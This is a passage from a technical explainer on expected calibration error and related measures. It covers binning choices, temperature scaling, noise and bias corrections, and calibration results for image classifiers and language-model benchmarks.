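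Two measures related to ECE can be computed from the same table. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 8%. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root, which gives 5.97%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than ECE on the same bins. The square of the RMS error is the reliability term from Murphy's partition, applied to confidence.

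A small bin can barely affect the ECE yet determine the maximum calibration error. If ten of 1,000 predictions had a confidence of 0.99 and all ten were wrong, a bin containing only those ten would add about one percentage point to the ECE, but the maximum calibration error would be 99%.

### From events to answers

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) introduced ECE and the maximum calibration error in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. To test a recalibration method for yes-or-no events, they compared the mean stated probability in each of ten bins with the share of cases in which the event happened. Their method, BBQ, sorts held-out predictions into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each prediction with the frequency of the event in its bin. It repeats this with different numbers of bins and averages the results, giving more weight to the binnings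 that fit the data better.

In one of their simulations, a classifier was 99% accurate but had an ECE of 14%. BBQ reduced the ECE to zero (to two decimal places) and left the accuracy at 99%. They also tested three common types of classifier on 30 real datasets, where BBQ did significantly better on both new measures than the uncorrected classifiers and three older recalibration methods.

Two years later, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) adapted ECE to networks that choose among many possible answers, such as 100 kinds of object in a photograph. They compared only the network's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer was right, using 15 equal-width bins. The steps above use this version.

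The change matters even when there are only two answers. The classifier in the first section understated the probability of harm by ten points for every request, although its confidence was perfectly calibrated. Its ECE is 10% by the 2015 definition and zero by the 2017 definition. Both versions are called ECE, so a reader who cares about understated harm needs to check which one a developer used.

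In the best-known result from 2017, Guo and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, misclassified 27.83% of the 10,000 test images and had an ECE of 16.53%. LeNet-5, a much smaller network of an older design, misclassified 44.92% but had an ECE of only 4.85%. Calibration also tended to get worse as they made networks deeper or wider. They suggested that this happens because developers train such networks on the log score. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can improve its log score on them only by becoming more confident, and it then becomes too confident on new images as well. They said they had not established the cause.

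This pattern describes the networks of 2017, and later designs do not necessarily follow it. Lane cites a study by Minderer and colleagues, which found that a model's structure matters more for calibration than its size, and that some recent image models are among the best calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also showed that a very simple correction removed most of the error. A classifier of this kind first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before that last step. If z_k is the logit of class k, the new probability of that class is

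exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the original probabilities (temperature T = 1) are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2 they become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Temperatures above 1 make the classifier less confident, and those below 1 make it more confident. The order of the classes stays the same, so the top answer and the accuracy don't change.

To choose T, the developer takes labelled cases that the network did not train on and finds the temperature with the best log score. Guo and colleagues set aside 5,000 images for CIFAR-100. The ECE of ResNet-110 fell from 16.53% to 1.26% and its maximum calibration error from 35.5% to 4.74%, while its test error stayed at 27.83%. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, has more than 10,000 adjustable numbers for 100 classes, and it fitted the 5,000 images so closely that the ECE on the test images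 rose to 25.49%.

A single temperature can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but not every kind of miscalibration. With two possible answers, a temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every probability away from it. The classifier that understated harm gives 0.2 and 0.8 where the frequencies are 30% and 90%. Both probabilities need to go up, but any temperature that raises one lowers the other. Platt scaling, an older method, could correct both because it multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds another.

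The experiments also exposed a weakness in the maximum calibration error. Guo and colleagues suggested this measure for high-risk uses, where the worst gap may matter more than the average one. But on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten categories, BBQ reduced the ECE of a ResNet-110 from 4.6% to 0.54% while its maximum calibration error rose from 33.78% to 72.64%. The worst bin can have held at most 74 of the 10,000 test images, because a larger bin with that gap would by itself push the ECE above 0.54%. It may have contained only one or two images that the network happened to get wrong. Guo and colleagues warned that the measure seemed very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suitable for small test sets. A large maximum gap is a reason to look at the cases in that bin, but we can't tell from the figure alone whether it reflects a dangerous error or bad luck.

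### What the top answer leaves out

Measuring only the top answer makes sense if no other answer will be used, but in medicine and safety work a less likely possibility can matter more. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that tells a patient there is a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The top-answer version of ECE checks only the 50% figure, so it doesn't measure whether the 10% estimate for aggressive cancer is calibrated.

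Suppose 1,000 patients receive this forecast, and 500 turn out to have a benign tumour, 300 the aggressive cancer and 200 something else. The top answer, "benign", has a confidence of 50% and is right 50% of the time, so the ECE is zero. But the aggressive cancer is three times as common as forecast. Gupta and Ramdas's remedy of checking confidence separately for each top answer would not reveal this either, because "aggressive cancer" is never the top answer.

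The class-by-class version treats each class as a separate yes-or-no event. The analyst compares the stated probability of aggressive cancer with how often patients have it, does the same for every other class, and averages the results. If we count "other conditions" as one class, the gaps for these patients are 0, 20 and 20 points, and the average is about 13 points. Kumar and colleagues call their measure of this kind marginal calibration error. (They abbreviate it to MCE, which is also the usual abbreviation for maximum calibration error.)

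The top-answer and class-by-class versions of calibration error can favour different corrections. Kumar and colleagues cite two other papers in which temperature scaling gave better calibration for the top answer than vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, but worse calibration class by class.

The class-by-class average also dilutes errors. For any one case, the stated probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one class is correct, so the gaps across all classes add up to at most 2. With 1,000 equally weighted classes, the average gap is at most 0.2%, even for a terrible model. Kumar and colleagues' formula weights each class by importance, so a hospital could give aggressive cancer more weight than a harmless cyst. It could also report the figure for aggressive cancer separately.

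An even stricter standard requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once. Among all patients given probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40% for the three outcomes, the outcomes must occur at those rates. Lane notes that failing to meet this standard could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. The standard is hard to check when there are many classes, because few cases share the same list of probabilities. Lane describes the top-answer version as the most common of the three, and it is the only one available for classifiers that report only their top answer.

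### Two forecasters ranked in opposite orders

Two forecasters answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Forecaster A gives every question a "yes" probability of 0.5. Forecaster B gives 500 questions a "yes" probability of 0.95 and the other 500 a "yes" probability of 0.05, and the answer B considers more likely is right 85% of the time in both groups.

| | A | B |
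|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.1375 |
| Log score | 0.69 | 0.49 |

A's ECE is 0 because A predicts 0.5 for every question and the answer is yes for exactly half of them. B's ECE is 0.10 because the answer is yes 85% of the time when B predicts 0.95, and 15% of the time when B predicts 0.05. A's Brier score is 0.25 on every question. B's is 0.0025 on each of the 850 questions where the answer B considered likelier was right and 0.9025 on each of the other 150, which averages to 0.1375.

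The rankings are opposite because ECE measures only calibration, which is one component of the Brier score. In Murphy's partition, B's overconfidence adds 0.01 to the Brier score, while B's ability to separate the questions subtracts 0.1225. Both terms are zero for A. Replacing B's 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.05 with 0.15 would reduce B's ECE to zero and improve B's Brier score to 0.1275. Recalibration can't improve A's score because A gives every question the same number.

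A can still be the better choice. Suppose A and B each estimate the probability that each of 1,000 requests is harmful, and an operator uses the first section's threshold of 0.1, with a loss of 0.1 for each false alarm and 0.9 for each miss. With A's probabilities, the operator blocks everything, including 500 harmless requests, for a loss of 50. With B's, the operator blocks the 500 requests at 0.95, of which 75 are harmless, and allows the 500 at 0.05, of which 75 are harmful, for a loss of 75. B separates harmful from harmless requests far better, but an operator who uses its probabilities without correcting them does worse than one who uses A's. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, B would be much better, with 150 errors to A's 500. The Brier score therefore gives the better general ranking here, while ECE detects miscalibration that causes larger losses at some thresholds.

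The two measures disagree on real and simulated data too. In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, applying isotonic regression, an older recalibration method, to a poor classifier improved the square root of the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.46 but worsened the ECE from 0.28 to 0.35. Guo and colleagues tested DenseNet-161, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and found an ECE of 6.28% and an error rate of 22.57%. Histogram binning, another older method, improved the ECE to 4.52% but raised the error rate to 48.32% and worsened the log score from 0.93 to 1.47. Histogram binning can raise the error rate because it recalibrates each class separately, which can change the top answer.

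In a recent example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a language model to forecast events, each with a different proper score as the reward, and tested them on 965 new questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the version trained on the log score had the lowest ECE.

### Why ECE is not a proper score

A forecaster gets the best expected value of a strictly proper score only by stating the true probabilities. ECE is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who states the overall base rate for every question can reach zero without knowing anything about individual questions. A forecaster who knows and states the true probability of every event can also reach zero, given enough cases for chance to even out, so the extra knowledge does not improve the ECE.

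An honest forecast can make ECE worse. Suppose a forecaster has given 80 events a probability of 0.7, and only 48 of them (60%) happened. She knows that the next 20 events will all happen. If she gives each a probability of 1, those forecasts have no gap, and her ECE over all 100 events is 0.8 × 0.10, or 8%. If she instead gives each a probability of 0.7, she has 100 forecasts of 0.7 and 68 events that happened, so her ECE is 2%. Her underconfidence on the last 20 events offsets her overconfidence on the first 80, which lowers her ECE, but her Brier score worsens from 0.200 to 0.218.

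The Brier score can't reward this trick because it averages a separate penalty for each event. Her earlier mistakes don't affect the penalty for her next forecast, so she always expects to do best by stating what she believes. With ECE, a forecast's effect depends on the other forecasts in its bin. Developers create the same incentive if they train a model to minimise ECE alone or use it to choose between models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes this objection to calibration measures and recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score.

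### Calibration error in tests of language models

One of the most widely seen calibration figures for language models comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked each model to write an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. Another model judged whether the answer was correct. The confidence is a number the model writes in its response, whereas the 2017 experiments computed a probability from logits.

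The benchmark reports the RMS version of calibration error, not ECE. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes how to calculate it by sorting the predictions by confidence, dividing them into bins of 100, and taking the root mean square of the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy. Phan and colleagues used code from a later paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, one of the benchmark's organisers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of whether models can prove research-level results in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure with a bin-size setting of 40, since it has only 398 problems. The models state how confident they are in each proof before a verifier accepts or rejects it.

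When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, the models that Phan and colleagues tested had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%. In late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%, which is a large difference for someone deciding when to trust an answer.

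The improvement since 2025 is harder to interpret, because calibration error on a hard test depends heavily on accuracy. A model that assigns 94% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of about 86% if it gets 8% of them right, and about 39% if it gets 55% right. The error falls only because accuracy rises, since the model's confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. The leaderboard figures don't separate this effect from real progress in judging uncertainty.

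As a check, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
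| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

Three of the four models would have had much lower calibration errors if their confidences had been random. The fourth, o3, looked far better calibrated than the others but was not significantly better than random. Han and colleagues found that its confidences were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with no strong visible relation to whether its answers were right. On a test where most answers are wrong, stating lower confidence is enough to reduce calibration error. If o3 had written "20%" after every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but its confidence, like A's, would have been useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

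The results reversed on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. o3 got 96.7% right but stated a mean confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. The older o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence on nearly every question and had calibration errors of 4%. When Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their confidence, o3's error fell to 9% with almost no change in accuracy. Calibration error therefore depends on the wording of the request and the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model.

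Missing confidence scores also affect the measured calibration error. In UK Government BEIS's open-source implementation of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the judge enters 100 if a response contains no confidence score, so a model that answers wrongly and omits its confidence is treated as completely certain.

Phan and colleagues took high calibration error as a sign that models make up answers instead of admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error measures this poorly. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0 if it invents every answer and 100% if it is always right.

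Benchmarks that test language models on forecasting real events often report both ECE and the Brier score. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes both because a forecaster can separate yes from no well enough to get a good Brier score while being overconfident. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) computes ECE from the probability of the event, as in 2015, with ten equal-mass bins. When a model declines to answer a question, the study assigns a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5, but leaves the question out of the ECE. A model could therefore improve its ECE by declining the questions on which it would have been overconfident.

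## How the number of bins changes the result (2019 to 2022)

ECE depends on the analyst's choice of bins as well as on the predictions. In an experiment from *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and stated its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. For the same answers and confidences, its ECE was 8.2% with ten equal-width bins, 9.5% with 15 and 10.2% with 20. It was 5.1% with ten equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of answers.

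Researchers have not agreed on a number of bins, and most use 10, 15 or 20, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022). They use ECE to estimate the true calibration error, which is the average gap they would find with unlimited data and no bins. Wide bins can make ECE too low because errors inside them cancel, and narrow bins can make it too high because they hold so few cases that chance alone produces gaps.

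### Wide bins hide errors

In the five-bin example from the previous section, the classifier was underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the next. If we merge those two bins, the new bin has 250 cases, a mean confidence of 61% and an accuracy of 61.2%. The two errors almost cancel out, and ECE falls from 5.75% to 4.85%. Merging the top two bins would not change ECE, because the classifier was overconfident in both.

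Kumar and colleagues proved that, with enough data to rule out chance, binning can never make the calibration error look larger than it is. Binning averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin, so gaps of opposite sign offset each other and shrink the measured error, while gaps of the same sign leave it unchanged. Splitting a bin can therefore only raise the measured error or leave it the same. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 does this, because it cuts each bin in half. Going from 10 to 15 moves the boundaries, so the measured error can rise or fall.

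Changing the number of bins can greatly change the ECE of the same predictions. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 55.3% and the accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is 0.3%. With 15 equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and the ECE is 46.5%.

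Using more bins does not guarantee that the binned error is close to the true error. Kumar and colleagues showed that for any set of bins chosen in advance, a model can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. In one such model, all the stated probabilities lie within 0.01 of 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens when the stated probability is below a cut-off and never happens when it is above. The cut-off is placed so that the event's overall frequency in the bin equals the mean stated probability, which makes the bin's gap zero. But at any single stated probability the event either always happens or never does, so the stated probability is wrong by at least 49 percentage points.

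A real model is unlikely to behave like this. If the frequency of the event changes smoothly with the stated probability, errors cancel very little within narrow enough bins. But Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this smoothness in practice, and that without smoothness, nobody can estimate the true error of a model that gives a continuous range of probabilities.

They also looked for hidden calibration error in a real classifier, VGG16, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories and was right 64.3% of the time. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate its confidence by Platt scaling, 5,000 to set the boundaries of equal-mass bins, and 25,000 to measure the RMS calibration error. The error was about 2% with 15 bins and higher with finer bins, and they concluded that the actual error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. They found the same pattern for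 ECE, and argued that earlier papers had made recalibrated models look better calibrated than they were.

### Narrow bins create errors

Using more bins can raise ECE by chance, because each bin then holds fewer answers. A rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that wider bins were masking miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 20 questions with confidence 0.9. We expect 18 right answers, but the model gets exactly 18 only 29% of the time. If it gets 16 or 20 right, the bin's accuracy is 10 percentage points below or above its confidence. ECE adds up the sizes of these gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

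We can derive the size of the effect for a perfectly calibrated model with n test cases split into B equal-mass bins of n/B cases each.

1. An outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Write s for its typical value over the test set. It is 0.3 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.5 when p is 0.5.
2. The gap in a bin is the average of n/B independent differences between stated probability and outcome, each zero on average. Its standard deviation is therefore s divided by √(n/B), which is s√(B/n).
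3. If the gap follows a bell curve around zero, its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation.
4. ECE is the average of these sizes over the bins.

So a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

√(2/π) × s × √(B/n).

With s = 0.3, this gives:

| Test cases | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
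| 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Four times as many bins double the noise, and four times as many cases halve it.

The approximation fails when bins hold very few cases, or when the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that a bin contains only a handful of the less common outcome. The gaps then no longer follow a bell curve. For example, with one case per bin and a confidence of 0.9 every time, the gap is 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. The ECE averages 18%, while the formula gives 24%. The formula also requires each bin to hold the same number of cases. If most cases fall into a few equal-width bins and s is similar everywhere, the noise is lower than the formula gives.

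This noise matters for some well-known results. The ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues tested on 10,000 small photographs had an ECE of 1.26% with 15 bins after temperature scaling. If s was around 0.35, a perfectly calibrated network would have scored about 1%. The improvement from temperature scaling was far too large to be noise, but the remaining error could be mostly noise, so it doesn't justify ranking this network below another that scored 1.1%.

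For the RMS error, the noise is about s√(B/n), without the factor of 0.8. On the 25,000 ImageNet test images, with s at 0.4, chance alone would produce an RMS error of about 1% with 15 bins and 2.5% with 100, unless the analyst corrected for it. The squares of the noise and the real error add, so a real error of 4% would still stand out with 15 bins.

The formula also shows a drawback of fixing the number of cases per bin, as the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* does with 100 answers in each. The noise then stays at about s/10, or 3 percentage points if s is 0.3, however large the test set is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for a squared version of calibration error, where the noise is sure to vanish only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. Noise of 3 points hardly matters for errors as large as those on the exam,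 but it would hide the difference between a very well calibrated model and a perfectly calibrated one.

Noise inflates the measured calibration error of well-calibrated models more than that of poorly calibrated ones. Suppose chance moves the gap in a bin up or down by three points with equal probability. If the true gap is eight points, the analyst measures 11 or 5, which average eight. If the true gap is zero, the analyst measures three points either way.

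### Testing ECE on models with a known error

A real model's true calibration error is unknown, so we can't tell how far ECE is from it. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore simulated models whose true error they could calculate. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted two curves to each, one for how often the classifier gave each level of confidence and one for how accuracy rose with confidence. Together, the two curves determine the true error exactly. They drew artificial test sets of various sizes from the curves, measured the calibration error on each, and compared the average over 1,000 test sets with the true error. They used the RMS version of calibration error.

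The simulated models only approximate the real ones. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the measured error averaged 8.4% on simulated data and was 6.7% on the real data. The simulations can still show how the measure behaves without matching any one network perfectly.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model by keeping the confidences of that ResNet-110 and setting its accuracy at every level equal to its confidence. They drew a million test sets of 200 cases each and measured the error with 15 equal-width bins. The true error was zero, but the measured error was systematically large. Even with 5,000 cases, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model could be too high by two percentage points. A measured error of 12% on 200 cases could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidences were spread.

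For models with realistic errors, the measured calibration error could be too high or too low. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the size of the test set. It also depended on the model's confidences and the shape of its errors, so no single number suited every model.

Equal-mass bins gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins in all three image datasets. The classifiers were very confident about most images, so equal-width binning put most cases in the top bin and scattered a few uncertain ones over the rest. In the RMS version, each non-empty bin adds about s²/n to the squared error by chance, regardless of how many cases it holds, where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the bin and n is the total number of cases. This adds more error with equal-width bins because most of them lie in the middle of the range, where s is large, while most equal-mass bins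 lie near 100% confidence, where s is small. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smallest on ImageNet, where the confidences were least concentrated.

This is good evidence for using equal-mass bins in the RMS version, but it may not apply as strongly to ECE, where a nearly empty bin adds less noise than a full one. Roelofs and colleagues left the absolute version for later work. Nixon and colleagues also point out that where predictions are sparse, an equal-mass bin must cover a wide range to collect enough cases, so errors within it can cancel.

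Another simulation tested how reliably an analyst could detect that a model was miscalibrated, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the true error had to exceed 10% to be detected. These limits held for the standard measure and for the improved one that Roelofs and colleagues proposed, although the improved one missed fewer errors with under 10,000 cases.

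### When the ranking depends on the binning

Binning can change how models rank, because it can distort ECE more for one model than another. The amount of noise depends on each model's confidences, and the amount of cancellation within bins depends on where the model's errors lie.

Roelofs and colleagues tested how the choice of calibration measure affects which recalibration method looks best. For each of their ten classifiers, they found which of temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression had the lowest measured error. They compared this with the result from curves fitted to the data, their best estimate of the true error. With the standard measure, which uses 15 equal-width bins, the best method was the same for three of the ten classifiers, about as many as expected from choosing at random. With their own measure, it was the same for seven. Ten classifiers are a small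 sample, and the comparison may somewhat favour their measure, because both it and the fitted curves assume that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

Nixon and colleagues recalibrated one CIFAR-10 image classifier with eight methods, then ranked the methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins and 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins, so equal-mass bins gave more consistent rankings, but those rankings still changed considerably with the number of bins.

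They also ranked the eight methods with 32 variants of calibration error. The variants differed in the type of bins and in whether they used absolute or squared gaps, covered all the classes or only the top answer, treated each class separately, and ignored tiny probabilities. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one variant. Temperature scaling came first under standard ECE, but fifth with equal-mass bins and everything else unchanged.

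Much of this disagreement may be noise. Histogram binning left a standard ECE of only 0.7% on CIFAR-10. If s was around 0.2, even a perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 10,000 images with 15 equal-mass bins would have an ECE of about 0.6%. When several methods leave errors near this level, their ranking is partly due to chance, and using different bins can change it. The variants that cover all the classes also measure something different from ECE, so they could disagree with it even with unlimited data.

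Rankings are more stable when the differences are large or the data are plentiful. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares recalibration methods for models that label every pixel of an image, which produces far more predictions than one label per image. The methods ranked in the same order with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. A second measure in the study, which gives every non-empty bin equal weight however few cases it holds, varied more with the number of bins.

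The order of the ECE values also stayed the same in the experiment with GPT-5.2, although the values themselves changed with the number of bins. With 10, 15 or 20 bins, the model had the lowest ECE when it stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, a higher one on a scale from 0 to 50, and the highest on the usual scale from 0 to 100. An evaluator could therefore have trusted that the 0-to-20 scale gave the lowest ECE, but not that the model's calibration error was below 10%.

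*Rescaling confidence* attributes the unstable figures to the model's tendency to state round numbers. On the 0-to-100 scale, most of its answers had a confidence of 90, 95 or 100, so most bins were empty or nearly empty. A small change in the boundaries could move a large block of answers from one bin to another. Equal-mass bins do not fully solve this, because if half the answers have a confidence of 95, any way of dividing them among several bins is arbitrary. When a model uses so few values, it is simpler to give each value its own group, as in Murphy's partition of the Brier score. Errors at different confidences then cannot cancel, and the analyst has no boundaries to choose.

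### Subtracting the noise

Meteorologists worked on this problem before machine-learning researchers did. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) showed that the usual calculation overestimates the reliability term. No decomposition can remove the bias completely, but the paper gave one that reduces it. Kumar and colleagues brought this debiased estimator into machine learning.

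It works on squared gaps. In a bin with m cases, mean stated probability c and observed frequency o, the usual squared gap is (c − o)². Chance moves o away from its long-run value, and on average this adds the variance of o to the squared gap. The variance can be estimated from the same data as o(1 − o)/(m − 1), so the debiased estimator uses

(c − o)² − o(1 − o)/(m − 1)

for each bin, and averages over bins as before, weighting each by its share of cases.

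Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, so the squared gap is 0.01. If the bin holds 20 cases, the correction is 0.16/19, or 0.0084. Subtracting it leaves 0.0016, equivalent to a gap of 4 percentage points. If the bin holds 200 cases, the correction is 0.0008, and the remaining gap is 9.6 points. The same 10-point gap is much stronger evidence of miscalibration in the larger bin.

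The result can be negative for a bin with a small gap. The analyst should keep these negative values because they offset the bins where chance made the gap too large. Resetting them to zero would bring the bias back.

The debiased estimator needs less data than the usual method. Kumar and colleagues proved that estimating the squared calibration error to within half of its true value takes a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of bins with the usual method, and roughly proportional to the square root of the number of bins with the debiased estimator. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first requirement by 100 and the second by 10. Kumar and colleagues also tested both methods on CIFAR-10, repeatedly drawing small samples from 7,000 test images and comparing each estimate with the error on the full set. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with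 few cases or many bins.

ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues propose an approximate one, which subtracts a simulated estimate of how much chance adds to the ECE. Neither correction recovers errors that have cancelled within a bin, so a debiased estimate with five wide bins can still be far too low.

### Choosing the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues proposed using the data to choose the number of bins. A classifier should be right more often when it is more confident, so if accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, the bins have probably become too small. Their method, the monotonic sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls between any two neighbouring bins. It then uses the previous number of bins.

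In the simulations of realistic models, the sweep had about 30% less bias on average than the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was better. Four or fewer bins worked best for these models, and the sweep often chose more. The sweep also cannot give a negative result, so chance always pushes its average above zero when the true error is zero. Both estimators were better than the standard measure.

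The sweep's assumption that accuracy rises with confidence can also be wrong. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate when its confidence is around 0.95 but only 70% accurate when its confidence is around 0.99, perhaps because some unusual inputs lead to wrong predictions with high confidence. The sweep treats this real drop as noise and keeps the bins wide enough to average it out. Narrow bins near the top of the confidence range can reveal this kind of error if they hold enough cases to tell a real drop from chance.

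Kängsepp and colleagues suggest a different way to choose the number of bins. They showed that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data and measuring its average distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Within each bin, the curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal, at the height that best fits the outcomes. With too few bins, the curve is too crude to follow the real errors (underfitting), and with too many, it follows chance variation (overfitting). The analyst therefore fits the curve on part of the test set with various numbers of bins, checks how well each predicts the outcomes in the rest, repeats this with different parts held out, and uses the number that predicts best overall. For an artificial dataset of 3,000 cases, this procedure gave 14 bins.

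Theory gives a rough guide to how the number should grow. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, assume that the frequency of the event changes smoothly with the stated probability. For equal-width bins, they prove that the expected distance between ECE and the true error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n),

where L limits how steeply the frequency can change. The first term covers cancellation and shrinks with more bins, and the second covers noise and grows. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n. A test set eight times as large should therefore have only twice as many bins, and the guaranteed error is then half as large. The bound is too loose to give an exact number of bins for a particular test set. Futami and Fujisawa also conclude that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on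 the true error, even on average.

The best number of bins also depends on the purpose. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) considers a test of whether a model is miscalibrated at all, rather than an estimate of by how much. The models forecast quantities instead of events, and if a model is calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles of its forecasts. In one example with 5,000 cases, the outcomes alternate between too many and too few, in 50 cycles across the range. With 10 or 50 equal bins, each bin covers whole cycles and the errors cancel completely, and 15 bins would also be far too few for this test. Kipnis calculates that an analyst could use up to 303 bins and still keep the combined chance of a false alarm and a miss at about 10%.

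### What to report with an ECE

An evaluator who reports an ECE should state the number of cases, the number of bins, whether the bins are equal-width or equal-mass, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared. The evaluator should also state whether the ECE concerns confidence or the probability of an event, and whether it has been corrected for noise. A table with the number of cases, mean stated probability and observed frequency in each bin lets readers see where the errors are and in which direction. Publishing the individual predictions and outcomes is better still, because readers can then recompute the ECE with other bins. If these are confidential, the evaluator can at least report the ECE for several numbers of bins.

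The most useful addition is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test, which is easy to simulate. The simulation keeps the stated probabilities, draws an artificial outcome for each case using its stated probability, and computes the ECE with the same bins. Repeating this a thousand times gives the average and the spread, and it works even where the formula fails.

Suppose a developer reports an ECE of 3.5% from 1,000 cases and 15 equal-mass bins, with s at 0.3. A perfectly calibrated model would average 2.9%, and roughly one such model in six would score 3.5% or worse, so the result is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 50,000 cases, a perfectly calibrated model would average 0.4%, so an ECE of 3.5% would leave no serious doubt of miscalibration.

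## Measures without fixed bins, and whether to measure calibration alone (2019 to 2026)

Several newer measures of calibration do without bins, but each still depends on an assumption or a tuning choice.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Kumar and colleagues' artificial model stated probabilities close to 0.5, but at each stated probability the event either always happened or never did. If these fixed outcomes follow no pattern from one stated probability to the next, and the model never states exactly the same probability twice, an analyst sees one outcome per probability and an even, patternless mix overall, however large the test set. The analyst can't distinguish these outcomes from tosses of a fair coin, for which the model would be almost perfectly calibrated. The squared calibration error is about 0 for the coin tosses and 0.25 for the fixed outcomes, so any estimate must be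 wrong by about 0.125 or more, on average, in at least one of the two cases.

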